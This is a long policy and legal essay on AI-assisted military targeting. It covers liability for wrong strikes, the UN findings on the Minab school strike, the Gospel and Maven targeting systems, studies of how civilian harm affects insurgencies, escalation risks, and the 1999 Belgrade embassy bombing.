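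Negligence is enough for a charge under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the US military's criminal code. Service members are derelict if they had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The major's best defence would be the colonel's instruction. If her orders allowed 20 seconds, the court may instead ask whether the colonel neglected his duty by giving them. Article 92 applies only to people in uniform, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who had left a database out of date.

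| Possible finding | What must be proved | Major who never doubted the software | Major who knew that one in ten was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| State breached the duty to verify | Staff skipped a feasible check | Yes | Yes |
| War crime under the Rome Statute | She knew that he was a civilian and meant to attack him | No | Very unlikely |
| War crime under the wider "wilful" standard | She accepted an unjustifiable risk that he was a civilian | No | Possible |
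| Colonel's command responsibility | She committed a crime that he should have known of and failed to stop or punish | No | Only if her act was a crime |
| Negligent dereliction of duty | She neglected a duty that she knew or should have known of | Likely, unless her orders allowed the short check | More likely |

### Does a known bias excuse the operator?

Coco writes about people who supervise autonomous weapons, but one of his examples closely resembles a targeting recommendation. A drone identifies a vehicle as military and asks its operator for permission to fire. The operator agrees, but the vehicle is a civilian car. Coco concludes that automation bias will usually rule out intent and knowledge. If the bias kept the operator from noticing any risk, it also rules out recklessness, unless the law extends recklessness to risks that the accused overlooked. A charge of negligence is still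 possible because it depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed.

Automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines, is therefore not a defence in its own right. Evidence of it helps the operator only if it supports her claim that she honestly believed the recommendation.

The same evidence makes the error foreseeable to the people who set up the procedure. In 2003, during the Iraq war, the operators of an American Patriot battery had about a minute to decide whether to trust the system's identification of an incoming missile. They trusted it and shot down a British aircraft, killing both crew members. An armed force that gives its operators hundreds of recommendations and 20 seconds for each can predict that they will approve some wrong ones. This is a good argument that the state failed to take feasible precautions and that whoever set the time limit was negligent. It is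 a weaker argument against the major, because having heard a lecture on automation bias does not prove that she saw a danger in this case. A warning on her screen that the phone had changed hands would be much better evidence.

The law creates a poor incentive. An operator or commander who has seen the software's error rate is easier to convict than one who has not, so an armed force could reduce its officers' exposure to prosecution by never measuring how often the recommendations are wrong. But failing to measure this would strengthen the case against the state.

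Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a war crime based on negligence, or even one with strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind. Sentences would be lower than for intentional crimes. The American legal scholar Jens Ohlin has proposed a new offence of recklessly committing an international crime. Strict liability goes too far, since it would punish an operator who read the file carefully and was still deceived. An offence of negligence is easier to defend, but prosecutors might use it mainly against the junior officer whose name is on the approval. To avoid that, the offence would have to cover the people who chose the threshold and the time limit.

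### The UN mission's findings on Minab

The strike on the school at Minab tests these distinctions. On 17 September 2026 the UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its report, A/HRC/63/61. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. According to the Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission reasoned that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian, that there was no evidence of military use, and that US forces had neither updated their intelligence nor confirmed that the building was a military objective. The mission considered this more than negligence because the United States had acted while "being aware of a substantial risk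 of striking a civilian object and acting recklessly".

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than criminal proof, and the mission cannot convict anyone. Its finding also concerns the United States, but recklessness is an individual's state of mind, so a prosecutor would have to identify a person who was aware of the risk and went ahead.

Most earlier analyses agreed that the United States had breached humanitarian law but were more cautious about calling the attack a war crime. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby, a retired senior Royal Air Force lawyer, thought that the attack appeared to breach the rules protecting civilians and civilian objects, but that it would be a war crime only if someone had intentionally directed it against civilians or a civilian object with the required knowledge. Just Security reached a similar conclusion under the Rome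 Statute and considered Article 92 the more realistic route to punishing individuals. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, made the fullest case for recklessness. She cited a joint statement of 2 April in which more than 100 US-based international-law experts said the strike could be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless.

Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* instead distinguished two cases by whether the attackers knew about the school. If they had failed to identify it, Amnesty saw gross negligence and a serious violation. If they knew it stood beside the base and attacked without feasible precautions, such as waiting until night, Amnesty considered the attack reckless and said it should be investigated as a war crime. The leaked facts fit the first case better, but the mission still found recklessness, reasoning that US forces knew they might be hitting a civilian object.

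Some lawyers who accept that the United States acted unlawfully in this war find the mission's case incomplete. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticises the mission's case, although the article's author has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

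The choice of crime is also open to argument. The Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, although the Red Cross lists it as a war crime under customary law. An attack is indiscriminate if, for example, the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. At Minab the missiles hit the building on the target list. One could call that a precise attack on a civilian object by mistake, and a prosecutor would then have to prove intent to attack a civilian object. The mission's reading is easier to defend if "military objective" means one that the attacker has done enough to verify, but then the failure to verify would be much of the proof of the crime.

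### Who was aware of the risk?

The best public evidence of what commanders knew is CNN's July report that they had approved targets despite alerts on old records. Just Security's March analysis assumed that nobody had specifically warned them. It also applied the test of whether they consciously disregarded clear information, which Article 28 reserves for civilian superiors. Military commanders can be liable for what they should have known. Applying the correct test does not by itself make a conviction likely, because command responsibility still requires a crime by a subordinate.

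As far as is known, the alerts flagged records that needed checking but did not identify this building as a school. Such an alert falls well short of establishing knowledge under Article 30. It could support a finding of recklessness, depending on how often flagged records were wrong and whether the commanders knew how often. If one flagged record in 500 failed to show that a site was civilian, the risk in any single approval was small, but a commander who approved 500 of them should have expected about one such mistake. No such error rate is public.

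What the attackers knew could also have changed during the attack. Just Security describes three missiles and reports that, after the first, the school was calling parents to collect their children. Leaked accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry mention only two missiles. If anyone controlling a later missile learned that the building was a school while they could still stop the missile, they could no longer claim to have made a mistake. If staff had programmed all the missiles in advance, the question would be whether the plan should have included a pause.

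The Straits Times reported that the mission found the United States had relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it. According to leaks from the inquiry, however, the outdated database entry was to blame. Both could be true if the information about the commander made the compound a higher priority and the old entry supplied the list of buildings.

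If the strike relied on an outdated record, the legal question is whether staff checked the building. If it relied on intelligence about a commander, they would also have had to check whether he was there and whether killing him could justify the expected civilian harm. Such intelligence would weaken the argument that routine processing of an old list caused the strike, since someone must have considered this site specifically. The mission worked without US cooperation. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

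The Straits Times reported that the US mission in Geneva did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the report. US officials had said earlier that their forces follow the law of armed conflict and would not deliberately attack a school. In June, President Trump said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* takes a similar position in legal terms, stating that mistakes and poor military judgement do not by themselves violate the duty to take precautions. That is a reasonable general rule, but it does not show that anyone took the precautions that were feasible at Minab.

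The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, has come closest to a public defence. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that he told Congress in May that the school stood on an active cruise-missile base. The mission, however, determined that the school was the intended point of impact. If the missiles had been aimed at a launcher and the blast had reached the school, the legal issue would be proportionality. Boothby considers the school's location a clear breach of Iran's own duty to protect civilians, though that would not excuse the United States.

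Courts may never resolve these questions. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report in Russian state media that relies on Iran's Press TV, says that Iran has begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries. European courts generally grant foreign states immunity for the wartime acts of their armed forces, a rule the International Court of Justice upheld in 2012. The US law that permits claims against the government excludes those arising from combat or events abroad. Iran is also considering going to the International Criminal Court. Neither country is a member, so Iran would probably have to accept the court's jurisdiction, which could expose Iranian officials to prosecution as well. The same UN mission found that Iranian authorities had committed crimes against humanity against protesters.

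### The duty to investigate and the records it needs

States must investigate credible allegations of serious violations by their own forces, without waiting for a violation to be confirmed. Just Security derives this duty from customary law and from Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, in which states undertake to "respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. US military rules also require reporting and investigation.

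The Pentagon chose an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation for Minab, in which an officer establishes the facts and recommends further action but does not try anyone. Kumar argues that such an investigation cannot by itself satisfy the duties to prosecute and to pay reparation. She also notes that US inquiries into earlier strikes, from Belgrade in 1999 to the Syrian town of Baghuz in 2019, examined the rules of engagement but did not investigate possible war crimes. Payments to victims came without admission of wrongdoing.

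Boothby wants the inquiry to be thorough, independent, impartial and effective, and its findings to be public as far as security permits. He approves of choosing a general from outside Central Command. An outsider can more easily judge the officers there, but the general still answers to Hegseth, the defence secretary. Kumar wants the inquiry to cover Hegseth's cuts to the staff who worked on civilian harm, which would be hard for a subordinate to investigate.

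Boothby's questions are a useful guide to the records armed forces should keep. He asks which images and other data the planners considered, which they left out and why, whether any of it suggested a school, and whether such doubts reached the people who decided. He also asks whether anyone estimated civilian casualties and how accurate the estimate was.

To answer these questions about an AI recommendation, investigators need the software version and every input, with its source and date. They also need the score, the threshold in force that day, the warnings on the operator's screen, and the name of anyone who dismissed a warning. Access times can show whether the operator opened the underlying file. If a language model summarised the evidence or drafted a legal justification, the record should also include the instructions it received and the text it produced.

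Staff may be unable to recreate this material later. Databases change, and Maven has moved from Claude to other models since the war began, so the same query could now produce a different answer. Unless the system saved the original output, investigators would have to rely on what the operator remembers of a screen they saw for 20 seconds. The missing annex in the Barisha case was a smaller example of this problem.

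Good records can also protect an operator. In the invented case, a log might show that nobody entered the phone's sale in the file until after the strike, which would support the major's account and direct the inquiry towards whoever maintained the data. It might also show that the colonel had received three complaints about his time limit. The officials who decide what the system records may therefore have personal reasons to record little.

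### Allies who supply intelligence

An ally can share responsibility for a strike that its own forces did not carry out. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for aiding another state's unlawful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful if the assisting state committed it. Lawyers disagree about whether the assisting state must also intend to assist the unlawful act.

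Suppose an ally supplied the intercepted call that linked the electrician to the missile crew. If the ally knew only that its intercepts went into a targeting system, it would probably not be responsible for his death. The case against it would be stronger if its liaison officers had read that one recommendation in ten was wrong and that operators spent 20 seconds on each, and it had kept sending intercepts without conditions. An ally that labels an intercept "unconfirmed" also has reason to ask whether the label stays visible after software combines the call with a hundred other inputs.

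The Red Cross reads the duty to "ensure respect" in Common Article 1 as requiring states to use their influence to stop violations by their partners. The United States does not accept that the article creates this duty. Many of its allies take a wider view, and they may face the issue more often as NATO members adopt Maven.

An intelligence officer who passed on a wrong recommendation in good faith would be hard to convict under the Rome Statute, which normally requires someone who assists with a crime to act for the purpose of facilitating it. However, the International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over nationals of its member states wherever they act, so a British or Polish officer who worked on an American strike could be prosecuted there even if the court had no jurisdiction over the American who ordered it.

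### Software suppliers

The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies. Coco mentions that someone might intentionally program unlawful targeting criteria into a machine, and a programmer who did so could be criminally responsible. A programmer who made an ordinary coding mistake would lack the intent, as the major did. The programmer may also have finished the work years before the war in which an armed force used it.

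A supplier's liability depends mostly on contracts and national law, and American law gives military suppliers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. This last condition could matter in a case like Minab, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. A supplier would have a weaker defence if it knew its customers were relying on a check the software did not perform and it did not warn them. No public evidence shows that Palantir knew staff expected Maven to do this.

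*Boyle* concerned a helicopter's escape hatch, a part with a design that officials could approve once. A supplier may change targeting software every few weeks, and the software's results also depend on data that the customer adds. It is uncertain whether a court would find that officials had approved "reasonably precise" specifications for the version used in a strike.

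## Can many accurate strikes still work against the aim of a war?

Accurate strikes, even many of them, can work against the aim of a war. A strike succeeds tactically if it destroys the intended target, but it advances the war's political aim only if the enemy then gives something up or loses the power to refuse. Studies of insurgencies mostly find that harming civilians sets a foreign army back, although the effect varies from place to place and one study of Chechnya found the reverse.

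### What a target ranking leaves out

In the invented war with the coastal state, the United States aims to reopen a shipping lane. Suppose the state has 100 missile launchers and US forces destroy 90 in a week. Shipowners and their insurers decide whether ships sail, and they may think the remaining ten launchers are enough to sink a tanker. Staff who measure progress by launchers destroyed will report 90 per cent success even if the lane is still empty. If ships will return only after an agreement with the coastal state, the next strike should be judged by how it affects the chances of one.

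Software ranks targets by values it can calculate from data, such as a launcher's range or the number of men an officer commands. A militia commander with 200 men would rank high. The data may not show that he has quarrelled with the enemy's leaders or that his clan keeps enemy forces out of two valleys. If an air strike kills him, the clan may join the enemy.

Negotiations are even harder to include, because diplomats often keep them secret from targeting staff. Staff also cannot tell from a diagram of who calls whom whether a leader's successor would be less competent or less willing to compromise. In July 2024 Israel killed Ismail Haniyeh, the head of Hamas's political bureau, while he was taking part in indirect ceasefire talks. Hamas replaced him with Yahya Sinwar, who had planned the attack of 7 October 2023. Israel later killed Sinwar too, and the two sides reached a ceasefire in January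 2025, so supporters of the killings can argue that they helped. No one could have determined beforehand, from a ranking of Hamas members by importance, whether they would.

Staff can add such knowledge by hand, for example by putting a person on a list of restricted targets. But someone has to know about the feud or the talks, and be free to mention them, before the strike. This problem is older than targeting software. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which kept rising even though the United States lost the war. Software produces such numbers faster and for many more targets.

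### The Gospel and the supply of targets

Israel's Gospel software searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that resemble known enemy targets. An analyst decides whether to pass on each recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said the military had once produced 50 targets in Gaza a year. In the war of May 2021, he said, its Targeting Directorate, which used such software, produced 100 a day, which would be a 730-fold increase in the rate.

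The comparison probably exaggerates the software's contribution. The directorate had hundreds of staff, and only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in Gaza in that war reportedly came from the Gospel. A lecturer interviewed by NPR estimated that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel might produce 200 in 10 to 12 days. By that estimate, the software is still 50 to 120 times as fast as the officers.

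In November 2023, a month into the next war, the military said the directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza. By mid-December it said it had struck more than 22,000. It has not published how many of them the Gospel proposed.

The Israeli military describes the Gospel, like Lavender, as an aid to analysts, who must check each target themselves. After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, identified a gap in the Gospel's data. The military had kept records of what analysts judged to be targets but had discarded records of what they examined and rejected. Software trained on such data is given few examples of suspicious buildings that turned out to be harmless. The institute's vice-president hoped the military had since corrected this.

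A larger supply of targets can also affect the decision whether to strike at all. The Israeli air force ran out of targets in Gaza in 2014 and again in 2021. When targets run out, leaders can stop, accept less valuable ones or bomb the same places twice, which the journalist Yuval Abraham says the military did. The shortage gives them an occasion to ask what more bombing would achieve, though it does not guarantee restraint. If the list refills every morning, they have to raise that question themselves, because the list never includes the option of stopping for the day and the operator judges only whether each recommendation is sound.

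When targets take little work to find, the standard for choosing them can also fall. A team that needs weeks to find one target will look for senior commanders. An official who had worked on earlier operations in Gaza told The Guardian that the military had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members, but that he believed it now bombed members' homes regardless of rank.

The software probably made the pace of strikes after the 7 October attack possible, but political leaders chose that pace. The Israeli government had set out to destroy Hamas and would have wanted far more strikes with or without the software. Nor did Israel have to attack every target on a long list. By Kochavi's account, it attacked only half of the targets that the directorate produced in May 2021.

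### How people react to civilian harm

Suppose an armed force carries out 100 strikes a month against an insurgent group and kills an average of 0.8 fighters per strike, or 80 in total. The group recruits 50 people a month regardless of the strikes, so it shrinks by 30. But if each strike also leads an average of 0.4 people to join, the group recruits 90 people and grows by 10, even though staff can truthfully report 80 enemy dead.

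Doubling the number of strikes might solve the problem, depending on how many fighters the extra strikes kill. With the same averages, the group would lose 160 fighters and gain 130. If the extra targets come from lower on the list and those strikes kill only 0.3 fighters each, the group would lose 110 and still gain 130. The result also depends on how people react to the strikes, which researchers have tried to measure in several wars.

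Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), tracked weekly civilian deaths and insurgent attacks in each of Iraq's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. Data on the deaths came from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit organisation, and data on the 168,730 attacks came from military reports. Condra and Shapiro compared weeks in districts with similar recent histories of violence, because troops may fire more often where they expect more attacks, so a simple correlation would prove little. They reasoned that, among these similar districts, whether a stray bullet or fragment hits someone is largely chance.

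Each civilian killed by the US-led coalition was associated with 0.16 more insurgent attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week. The median incident killed two civilians and the average district had about 277,000 residents, so a typical incident corresponded to roughly 0.9 extra attacks. The effect lasted two to five weeks. When insurgents killed civilians, their attacks tended to fall, although the evidence for this was weaker in this comparison.

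Condra and Shapiro's explanation is that angry civilians stop telling troops where insurgents are. In line with this, gun attacks and roadside bombs, which informers can help prevent, increased, but rocket and mortar fire from a distance did not. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (2021), Shaver and Shapiro later tested the idea with declassified records of tips from the public. Tips fell after coalition forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents did.

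The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Condra and Shapiro also ran a countrywide regression on week-to-week changes, which gives 0.0027 extra attacks per death per 100,000 residents, about one-sixtieth of the other estimate. Part of the gap may arise because the comparison of similar weeks leaves out three large groups of weeks with very little violence. The effect was also absent from the less urban half of the districts. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper that both men co-wrote, found a violent reaction in Afghanistan but nothing similar in Iraq. Shapiro told an audience in Washington that avoiding two incidents that harmed civilians in an average Afghan district would mean one fewer attack there over the next six weeks, as reported by RFE/RL.

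*Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013) examined attitudes in Afghanistan instead of attacks. Telling a stranger whether he supports the Taliban is dangerous for a villager, so the survey asked indirectly. Interviewers asked men in 204 villages, in five mainly Pashtun provinces, about proposed reforms. They randomly told some men that the Taliban backed a reform, told others that the NATO-led force ISAF backed it, and mentioned no backer to the rest. If men like a reform more when they hear that the Taliban support it, they probably have some sympathy for the Taliban.

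Men who said that ISAF had harmed them or their families supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban reduced support for the Taliban only slightly and did not increase support for ISAF. Lyall and his co-authors attribute the difference to group loyalty, which makes people more willing to excuse harm by their own side. ISAF's later attempts to make amends with victims appeared to repair some of the damage, but ISAF had approached only a few of them.

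The researchers randomised the endorsements but not the harm, so men who already favoured the Taliban may have been quicker to blame ISAF. In the working-paper version, Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011), 37 per cent of 2,754 men reported harm by ISAF in the past year, and 33 per cent reported harm by the Taliban. In its own records for 2010, ISAF attributed 89 per cent of incidents with civilian deaths or injuries to the Taliban. The survey also counted damage to property, which explains part of the gap, but some villagers may have blamed ISAF for Taliban bombs because its presence had attracted them. An army can therefore lose political support over more harm than its own forces cause.

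The main counterexample comes from Chechnya, where Russian artillery shelled villages indiscriminately between 2000 and 2005. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) matched shelled villages with similar ones that were spared, and compared insurgent attacks before and after. Attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24 per cent relative to the others, and deadlier shelling did not provoke more attacks. Villagers may have blamed the insurgents for drawing fire, or the insurgents may have lost food and shelter. The insurgents may also have moved their attacks elsewhere, an objection Lyall addresses. The law forbids indiscriminate shelling whatever its results, but the study is evidence against the claim that harming civilians always strengthens an insurgency.

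Strikes that hit only fighters can also provoke more attacks. *Beheading the Hydra* (2018), a study of the Iraq war, found that violence against insurgents was at first followed by more insurgent attacks, but that the effect shrank as the violence intensified. It argues that a group under light or moderate pressure attacks to show that it is still strong. This gives some support to commanders who want software to increase the pace of strikes, since a moderate campaign may be the least effective kind.

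None of these studies measured who won. Condra and Shapiro acknowledge that actions that increase attacks for a few weeks could still help bring about a settlement later. The evidence is good enough that planners should treat likely civilian harm as a military disadvantage and estimate it before a campaign against insurgents, but it is too uneven to predict how large that disadvantage will be in a particular town.

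### Wars between states

The findings apply only partly to a war such as the one between the United States and Iran. Troops in Iraq depended on local people to identify insurgents who lived among them. American forces can find an Iranian naval base by satellite, whatever nearby residents think of the United States. A state can also conscript soldiers, so its army depends less on angry volunteers. If a missile factory is destroyed, the state cannot quickly replace it. Accurate strikes can therefore weaken a state's forces even when they turn its whole population against the attacker.

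Other harms could be larger in a war between states. A government whose people are grieving may find it harder to offer concessions, or easier to unite citizens who had opposed it. An ally may refuse the use of its bases, and another state may enter the war. The studies of Iraq, Afghanistan and Chechnya did not measure these effects. They are more relevant to Gaza and Somalia, where armed groups live among civilians.

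### Somalia before and after Maven

US forces introduced Maven's image recognition in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. They were fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, from the air and with special forces. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The first three rows below use counts from a summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row is derived from those counts.

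| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the additional deaths, roughly 35 of 54, came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from a higher toll per strike, which could be due to chance. Only about nine of the earlier strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians. If four more had done so, the share would have been one in five in both periods.

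A longer comparison gives the opposite result. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites Airwars' totals of at least 134 civilian deaths in 276 strikes and ground operations during President Trump's first term, or 0.49 per strike or operation, and at least 59 in 67 under his two predecessors, or 0.88. Whether strikes became more or less dangerous to civilians depends on where the comparison starts.

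The rules also changed in 2017, shortly before Maven arrived. Strikes in Somalia had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities", which loosened those conditions, and his administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Bot Mutiny adds that the military came to rely more on private contractors. Because the looser rules already applied during part of the "before" period, comparing the two periods does not separate the effect of the rules from that of the software.

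Later events suggest that the rules mattered more. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* reports 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 in President Biden's four years and at least 190 since Trump's return. Strikes fell by three-quarters under Biden even though the Pentagon kept developing Maven. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth loosened the rules again. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) reports 124 strikes that year, nearly double the previous record of 63 in 2019, and that a spokeswoman for US Africa Command linked the increase to Hegseth's directive. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 US and coalition air operations in four countries, which also linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm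 they may accept.

Looser rules and faster software could have reinforced each other, because permission to strike more often is of little use without more targets. To separate their effects, researchers would need to know which strikes relied on Maven, which the Pentagon rarely discloses. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. The investigation still supports the narrower point that no public evidence from Somalia shows Maven reducing civilian harm.

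US Africa Command disputes the number of civilian deaths. By February 2020 it had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia, a woman and a child killed by a strike in April 2018. Yet its internal documents, obtained by The Intercept (2020), listed seven reports of harm from the first half of 2019 alone. By mid-2026 the command had acknowledged six deaths, while Airwars estimated as many as 170.

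Those more recent figures come from a Guardian investigation relayed by Al Jazeera's Arabic site, which also describes the state of the war. Al-Shabaab still holds large parts of the country, and in 2025 its fighters came within 40 kilometres of the capital, Mogadishu. Some analysts call this a "strategic stalemate". The strikes may have kept al-Shabaab from taking the capital, but hundreds of them, under several presidents, have not defeated the group.

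### The military case for speed

Some targets can be hit only for a few minutes. A mobile launcher that staff find at noon may fire at a city at 12:10 and be gone by 12:30. If it fires because the review was slow, the people it kills will not appear in any count of civilian harm from American strikes. Fast targeting can also save soldiers caught in an ambush, and if it destroys an enemy's missile force in a week instead of three months, it may spare both sides much of a war. A Palantir spokesperson made a broader version of this argument in reply to the Somalia investigation, calling Maven's technology critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

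When insurgents surprised American or NATO troops in Afghanistan, aircraft often rescued them. Yet Human Rights Watch, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When Airpower Kills Civilians*, found that high civilian losses almost always came from these fluid, rapid-response strikes. Better software might reduce those losses by showing pilots where civilians are, but it might also lead commanders to treat more situations as emergencies.

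The war with Iran has not yet shown that striking faster shortens a campaign. Maven helped US forces strike thousands of targets within weeks, but American operations against Iran were still under way in late September. With slower strikes, the campaign might have lasted even longer, or more Americans might have died.

Commanders can sometimes protect civilians without sacrificing military results. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm cases in Afghanistan. As special operations forces harmed civilians less often, more of their missions succeeded. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so the figures do not prove that restraint itself improved results. They do fit her argument that striking the wrong target wastes resources.

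### Political costs, from Kabul to Minab

Partner governments have objected to American strikes that commanders considered successful. In November 2008 the Afghan president, Hamid Karzai, said he would ground US warplanes if he could. The U.S. Army's *Balancing kinetic effects of Airpower with Counterinsurgency objectives in Afghanistan* reports that the Afghan cabinet demanded talks on a formal agreement to limit air strikes, and concludes that civilian deaths had damaged American strategic aims. In early 2024 Iraq's government condemned US strikes on its territory, saying they had hit Iraqi security forces and civilian sites. An American official said Maven had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

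So far, the documented consequences of the Minab strike are mostly legal and reputational, chiefly the UN mission's findings and Iran's reported court cases. Crootof, who teaches law at the University of Richmond, blamed the Pentagon for scrapping policies meant to prevent such mistakes. There is little public evidence that the strike changed American opinion of the war or led an ally to withhold bases or intelligence, and either effect would be hard to separate from reactions to the war as a whole. The military effect is clearer, since the missiles that hit the school did nothing to weaken Iran's navy.

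## How can a recommended strike widen a war?

Even a strike that destroys only its intended target can draw another state into a war or provoke an enemy into using weapons it had held back. Both are forms of escalation, an increase in a conflict's intensity, scope or number of parties. Targeting software can make escalation more likely if its data omit what makes a target politically dangerous to hit, or if it helps armed forces strike faster than governments can negotiate. A state may also take a mistaken strike for a deliberate attack, as China did when American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

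### Political facts missing from the data

Suppose the warehouse in the invented port town does hold anti-ship missiles, and 12 engineers from a nuclear-armed third state maintain them and sleep upstairs. The label is correct and the strike may well be lawful. But if it kills the engineers, their government will have to respond, and it may send warships or air-defence crews to the coast. Satellite images of lorries don't reveal the engineers' nationality, though someone at a foreign ministry might know it.

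A head of state will rank near the top of any list of commanders, although he may be the only person who can order their forces to stop fighting.

Governments sometimes take such risks knowingly. On 1 April 2024 an Israeli air strike on a building in Iran's embassy compound in Damascus killed two Iranian generals. Twelve days later Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, its first direct attack on the country from Iranian territory. The generals' rank would have put them high on most target lists, but a ranking by military value would not have shown how Iran would respond to an attack on its embassy.

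Some sites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A radar that guides air defences may also warn of a nuclear attack. An attacker that wants a safe route for its bombers has good reason to destroy the radar, but the defender then has to wonder whether its nuclear weapons are the next target.

### Strikes that outpace diplomacy

A mediator may need 36 hours to carry an offer to the enemy's leaders and return with an answer. In that time, forces that strike 340 targets a day, as the US did early in the war with Iran, will hit about 510. One of those targets may be the official who was going to reply. The leaders may also conclude from the bombing that the offer isn't serious.

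A commander can order a pause, though the enemy may use it to move its launchers. Slower staff work used to create such pauses by accident. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, generally favour using AI in national security but accept that its speed can be a weakness in a crisis, when leaders may need to slow events down.

Faster strikes by one side can also push the other to act faster, even if neither government wants a larger war. Suppose one side's staff need three hours to find a missile launcher and arrange a strike, while the other side's crews need 30 minutes to fire. The crews' government can wait to confirm that it is under attack before it gives an order. If software cuts the three hours to 20 minutes, it may lose the launcher while it waits. The government may then let junior officers fire without asking, or keep its missiles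 ready at all times. The first side sees missiles on alert, cannot tell whether they are there for defence or attack, and has a new reason to strike early.

Cold War strategists worried about the same problem with ballistic missiles. The argument relies on incentives that governments can weaken with hotlines, dispersed launchers and agreed limits, so it doesn't show how often faster targeting would lead to a wider war.

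### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The Belgrade bombing involved no AI. A US under secretary of state explained it in detail in a presentation to the Chinese government, *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), and the CIA's director did so in testimony to Congress, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999).

In the spring of 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo, CIA officers proposed attacking the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. They had its address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but guided bombs need coordinates. None of the three maps they used showed the directorate or the correct location of the Chinese embassy.

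An intelligence officer therefore estimated the location with a technique soldiers learn for land navigation. He took the known addresses of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east, drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, and wrongly assumed that the house numbers ran the same way on both streets. His lines led to the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the real directorate.

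The CIA reviewed the proposal in three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file included no warning that the location was an estimate, so reviewers at US European Command and the Pentagon treated it as established. European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those a mapping analyst had entered in the database. Tenet called this check circular, since it could only confirm that the two matched.

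Staff also searched for embassies, hospitals and schools near the target. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases still placed it at its old site, about four miles away. The no-strike list had the same error because its compilers had not built it independently. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, and its address was in the phone book. A 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but nobody entered it in a database. Tenet explained that the databases existed to record targets, so places nobody intended to attack got little attention.

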